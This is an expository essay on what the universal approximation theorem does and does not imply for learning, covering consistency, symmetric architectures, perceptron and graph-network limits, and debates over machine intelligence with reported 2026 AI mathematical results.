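Whether density is necessary for learning depends on what the learner has to achieve. Teachers often call it necessary but not sufficient, and Hutter tells students that "Representation is necessary but not sufficient for learnability". For a single target $f^*$, representation is necessary because a learner cannot return a function close to $f^*$ if its class contains none. Density requires a good approximation to every continuous function, and hardly anyone needs to learn them all.

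### Consistency on every distribution

A method is consistent if its error tends to the best possible as the sample grows. To be consistent on every distribution, a method must be able to output functions arbitrarily close to every target in mean square, under every input distribution, which is a form of density. To see why, let $F$ contain every function the method can output, at any size, and suppose that for some target $f^*$ and some input distribution, every function in $F$ has a mean squared gap of at least $\delta>0$ from $f^*$. If the method is trained on noise-free examples of $f^*$ from that distribution, the best possible loss is zero, but the method's loss is at least $\delta$ however large the sample, so it is not consistent.

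This property is slightly weaker than density in the uniform norm. For example, every continuous function on $[0,1]$ that reaches $1$ or $-1$ somewhere is at least 1 away from the zero function in the uniform norm. But under any distribution, some narrow interval has a tiny probability, so a function in this set that is zero except for a spike of height 1 in that interval is close to zero in mean square. Similarly, changing any other continuous target within such an interval so that it reaches 1 gives a function in the set that is close to that target in mean square.

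For a class of continuous functions closed under sums and scalar multiples, the two properties are equivalent, and Cybenko's argument shows why. If such a class is not dense in the uniform norm, there is a non-zero signed measure against which every member integrates to zero. Taking the absolute value of this measure and rescaling it gives a probability distribution. Let $h$ be $1$ where the original measure is positive and $-1$ where it is negative. Under the probability distribution, the product of $h$ and any member of the class has mean zero, so no member approximates $h$ better than the zero function, whose mean squared error is 1.

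Classification with yes/no labels doesn't require density, because it only matters which side of the threshold a prediction falls on. Decision trees that output only 0 or 1 differ from the constant function $1/2$ by $1/2$ everywhere, so they are not dense, yet they are flexible enough for consistent classification.

### Targets that need no dense class

A linear model learns a linear target from fewer examples than a more flexible model would need. If the model can represent the target and the outputs have noise with variance 1, a least-squares fit of $p$ coefficients to $n$ examples has an expected squared error of $p/n$ at the sample inputs. With ten inputs, a linear model has 11 coefficients, so 1,000 examples bring its error to 0.011. A lookup table with ten cells per axis has ten billion cells, and the same examples fall in at most 1,000 of them.

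A linear model can be the better choice even when the target is not quite linear. Suppose the best linear fit has a mean squared gap of 0.02 from the target, while some polynomial of degree at most 6 matches it exactly. In ten variables, such a polynomial has 8,008 coefficients. With 100,000 examples, the linear model has an error of 0.0201 and the fitted polynomial has an error of 0.080. The polynomial does better only with more than about 400,000 examples, and the linear model's error never falls below 0.02 however many examples there are.

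Symmetry offers another reason to give up density. The total price of a basket of goods doesn't depend on the order in which the shopper picked them up. A DeepSets network builds this in by computing

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^m\phi(x_i)\Big),$$

where $\phi$ and $\rho$ are ordinary networks. Reordering the items leaves the sum unchanged. These networks are not dense in the continuous functions. With two inputs in $[0,1]$, the target $x_1-x_2$ is $1$ at $(1,0)$ and $-1$ at $(0,1)$, and a DeepSets network gives the same output at both points, so it is off by at least 1 at one of them. According to *Expressive Power of Invariant and Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2020), they are universal among the *invariant* functions, those that do not change when the inputs trade places.

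An invariant target loses nothing by this. Take any network $g$ within $\varepsilon$ of an invariant target $f$, and let $\bar g$ be the average of its outputs over all orderings of the inputs. Each reordered copy of $g$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $f$, so the average is too. If all orderings of an input are equally likely, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar g-f)^2\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(g-\bar g)^2\big],$$

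so averaging never raises the mean squared error, and it lowers the error whenever $g$ was not already invariant. Ten items have 3,628,800 orderings, which is why designers prefer a sum inside the network.

Building in a symmetry can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. A yes/no function of ten bits that doesn't change when the bits are reordered depends only on how many of them are 1, so 11 values determine it and there are only 2,048 such functions. With 72 examples, the probability that some invariant function with an error of $1/8$ or more fits them all is below $1/7$. Without the symmetry, the same guarantee takes at least 512 examples. Purely convolutional networks give up generality in a similar way, using shifts of an image, which is why they needed fewer examples.

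### What has to be added

Density is sufficient for consistency if the function class grows slowly enough with the sample size and the learner finds the best fit. Guaranteeing an error bound at a given sample size also requires a limit on the target functions, such as a bound on Barron's constant $C$. A guarantee for a network trained in practice must also cover the training algorithm.

Amran, Gilat and Levie (2026), in *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs*, give conditions for both density and learning from samples on a space of inputs with a notion of distance. Density follows from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem if the space is compact (the general form of "bounded and closed") and the models meet the theorem's other conditions. A bound on the gap between training and test error follows if finitely many small balls cover the space and the models share a limit on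 how fast their outputs can change. Each model is then nearly constant within a ball, so it behaves like a lookup table with one cell per ball.

A class of models that meets the Stone–Weierstrass theorem's conditions for density cannot have a shared limit on steepness unless all its models are constant. The theorem requires the class to contain every multiple of each model, and the multiples of a non-constant model become arbitrarily steep. The method of sieves avoids this conflict by raising the limit as data arrive.

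### Ruling designs out

The concept of density is most useful when a design lacks it, and the classic case is the perceptron's failure on exclusive-or. A perceptron can compute 14 of the 16 yes/no functions of two bits, all but exclusive-or and its negation. It can compute only 104 of the 256 functions of three bits, and 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four bits, about 3%. The perceptron's learning rule finds suitable weights whenever they exist, so training doesn't cause these failures. No deep network has as good a training guarantee.

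The proof that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or rules out less than people thought. Hutter's lectures blame it for the first "winter" of neural network research, a slump in interest, although it concerned only networks without a hidden layer. If a class of functions cannot represent a target, neither can any smaller class inside it, but a larger class might. Exclusive-or equals $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, so a perceptron can compute it if given the product $x_1x_2$ as a third input. Changing the activation also works, because $\sin^2\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}(x_1+x_2)\big)$ is 0, 1 and 0 when the inputs sum to 0, 1 and 2.

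Networks with a polynomial activation and fixed depth also fail the density test, however wide they are. Yet one hidden layer of squaring units is exactly right for Li and colleagues' task of comparing two sums of squares. Failing the test therefore rules out a design only for the targets it cannot approximate.

The test can be applied to graph networks, a design in current use. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In a message-passing network, each node holds a list of numbers. At each layer, it adds up its neighbours' lists and feeds the sum, together with its own list, to a small network that all the nodes share. After the last layer, the message-passing network averages the nodes' lists and computes its output from the average.

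In both a ring of six identical nodes and a pair of separate triangles, every node has two neighbours. If all nodes start with the same list and each layer updates a node's list using only its own and its neighbours' lists, the lists remain identical after any number of layers. The network therefore gives both graphs the same output, whatever its width, depth or weights. If the target is the number of triangles, which is 0 for the ring and 2 for the pair, the network is off by at least 1 on one of them. The same happens with two hydrocarbons, decalin and bicyclopentyl, if the network's only input is which atoms share a bond.

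Message-passing networks can separate two graphs exactly when the Weisfeiler–Leman (1-WL) test can. The test gives every node a colour, repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and its neighbours' colours, and compares the final colour counts. *Aligning Transformers with Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024) credits this limit to two 2019 papers, by Morris and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues.

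Density is computationally harder to achieve for graphs than for ordinary lists of numbers. As *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (2021) explains, a class can approximate every continuous invariant function if and only if it can separate all graphs that differ in structure. Such a class would solve the graph isomorphism problem, for which *Graph Neural Networks for Causal Inference Under Network Confounding* (2022) reported no known polynomial-time algorithm. Designers can increase separating power by giving each node its own label, but many don't, because the output may then depend on the labelling and the network loses the invariance that made it efficient. László Babai, Paul Erdős and Stanley Selkow showed in 1980 that a simple colouring method tells almost all graphs apart, so the limit matters mainly for very regular structures and for targets, like counting rings, that depend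 on them.

Showing that a design is not dense is informative because one short proof covers every training procedure, sample and choice of weights, and identifies a target that the design cannot approximate. Knowing that a design is dense is much less useful because nearly every design is. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate designs would succeed at a task that requires density, and 85 of the other 90 are also dense. The 5 designs that are not dense are certain to fail, but a dense design has only a 10 in 95 chance of success, hardly better than the original 10 in 100.

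### From approximation to intelligence

Some enthusiasts ask much more of the theorem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person has perceived so far to what the person does next.
2. For any function, some neural network approximates it as closely as desired.
3. So some neural network behaves intelligently.
4. So people can make an intelligent machine by training neural networks.

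The theorem covers continuous functions on a bounded region, and people do not always react to the same situation in the same way. We can repair the premises by limiting the length of the history and letting the function output probabilities of actions. With those changes, some network does behave like an intelligent person, to within any tolerance.

The gap lies between the existence of such a network and anyone's ability to make it. The first three steps work equally well for lookup tables. Conversations of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 number about $10^{4699}$, and some table lists a brilliant reply to every one of them. Nobody concludes that the way to build an intelligent machine is to fill in that table. To get to the last step, one would have to show that a network of feasible size is enough, that the available data identify it and that training finds it. Density settles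 none of this. (Ned Block, who imagined such a table in 1981, denied that it would be intelligent at all, so even the third step depends on what one means by the word.)

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the argument from the opposite side, holding that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They attribute the argument to "NN-connectionists" and cite the 1989 theorems but no proponent. They agree that the theorem shows "representational capacity is not the bottleneck", but object that it proves only existence, concerns bounded domains while natural systems have open and shifting ones, and assumes a stable target function. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), a paper on the limits of general AI, likewise calls it a weak "existence theorem".

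The objection about existence is correct and is enough to defeat the argument. The objection about domains matters for quantities that can grow without limit, but much less for text, because a language model reads at most a fixed number of symbols. Its possible inputs therefore form a finite set, on which every function is continuous. A changing world does produce inputs unlike the training examples, but that is a sampling problem. Adding the context to the input can often make an unstable target stable. For example, the meaning of a remark may shift during a conversation, but it is a fixed function of the remark and the conversation together. This fails if the relevant context leaves no trace in the input.

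Landgrebe and Smith base their own case on the concept of *ergodicity*. In an ergodic process, the average over one long run equals the average over all possible runs. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth rises 5% a round, while a typical player loses about 5%. After 100 rounds, the average is 131 times the initial stake, and the typical player has about half a percent of that stake left. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the data a machine meets in use never come from the distribution that supplied its training data. They conclude that even an excellent fit guarantees nothing about later performance and that no adequate model is obtainable.

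Their gamble is easy to learn, however. After a few hundred rounds, one can identify the two factors, estimate the odds, and from these predict everything about the process that is predictable. Landgrebe and Smith reply that so simple an example does not generalise to real complex systems. But then complexity blocks learning, through a supposed lack of recurrent patterns, and non-ergodicity alone does not establish that lack.

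A more general reply is that the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove failure. A linear model that learns a linear target from inputs between 0 and 1 also predicts correctly at 10. An impossibility proof needs a bound like the one for parity, which limits every algorithm of a certain kind on a specified family of targets. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such bound. They also accept that humans are wholly physical and that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, so at least one physical system can do this. They answer that nobody could obtain a model of the brain, which has roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles. That is an argument against simulating a brain particle by particle, a possibility that other defenders of machine intelligence infer from the idea that computers can simulate any physical system. It doesn't show that an intelligent machine would have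 to be such a simulation.

### The evidence from performance

Landgrebe and Smith also attack the benchmark scores that people cite as evidence of machine intelligence. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions. These audits bear on what particular scores measure, and Landgrebe and Smith concede that they are no evidence for impossibility. But they predict that machines will fail on fresh, continually renewed tests because they cannot cope with sequences "absent from their training material".

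Long-open mathematical problems are a good check on that prediction, because no training set contains a solution nobody has found. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model used ideas from algebraic number theory to disprove Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. That August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* added more results, including the existence of non-sofic groups, a central open question in group theory. The model generated the arguments for roughly $2,000 in tokens, then formalised each one for the proof checker Lean. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* added a much larger batch.

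On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its correctness the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by two routes. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, points out that one has a Lean proof and the other, which builds on Morrison's earlier work, does not yet.

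The amount of human help varied. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's 377 October results, most of which came from a single prompt. OpenAI's September proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity is harder to credit to the model alone, because *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports questions about unpublished research by outside mathematicians.

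Together, these results are strong evidence against the claim that machines cannot go beyond their training material. They also show that a failure to date proves little. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis and only improved a related bound, but the proof came three months later.

These proofs bear much less on the thesis about open-ended environments. Mathematics has fixed rules, and a checker can reject a wrong proof before anyone relies on it. Landgrebe and Smith could accept every one of these proofs and still deny that a machine will cope with years of changing human affairs. They call language models very effective in software engineering when people review the output carefully. They claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence, so a single machine that stayed reliable through long, unplanned change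 would refute them, but failures by particular systems cannot establish their claim.

The proofs don't support the argument from universal approximation either. Cybenko's theorem also applied to the networks of 1989, which could do none of this, and it would still be true if the newer systems had failed. The newer systems added scale, data and better training, none of which the theorem covers.
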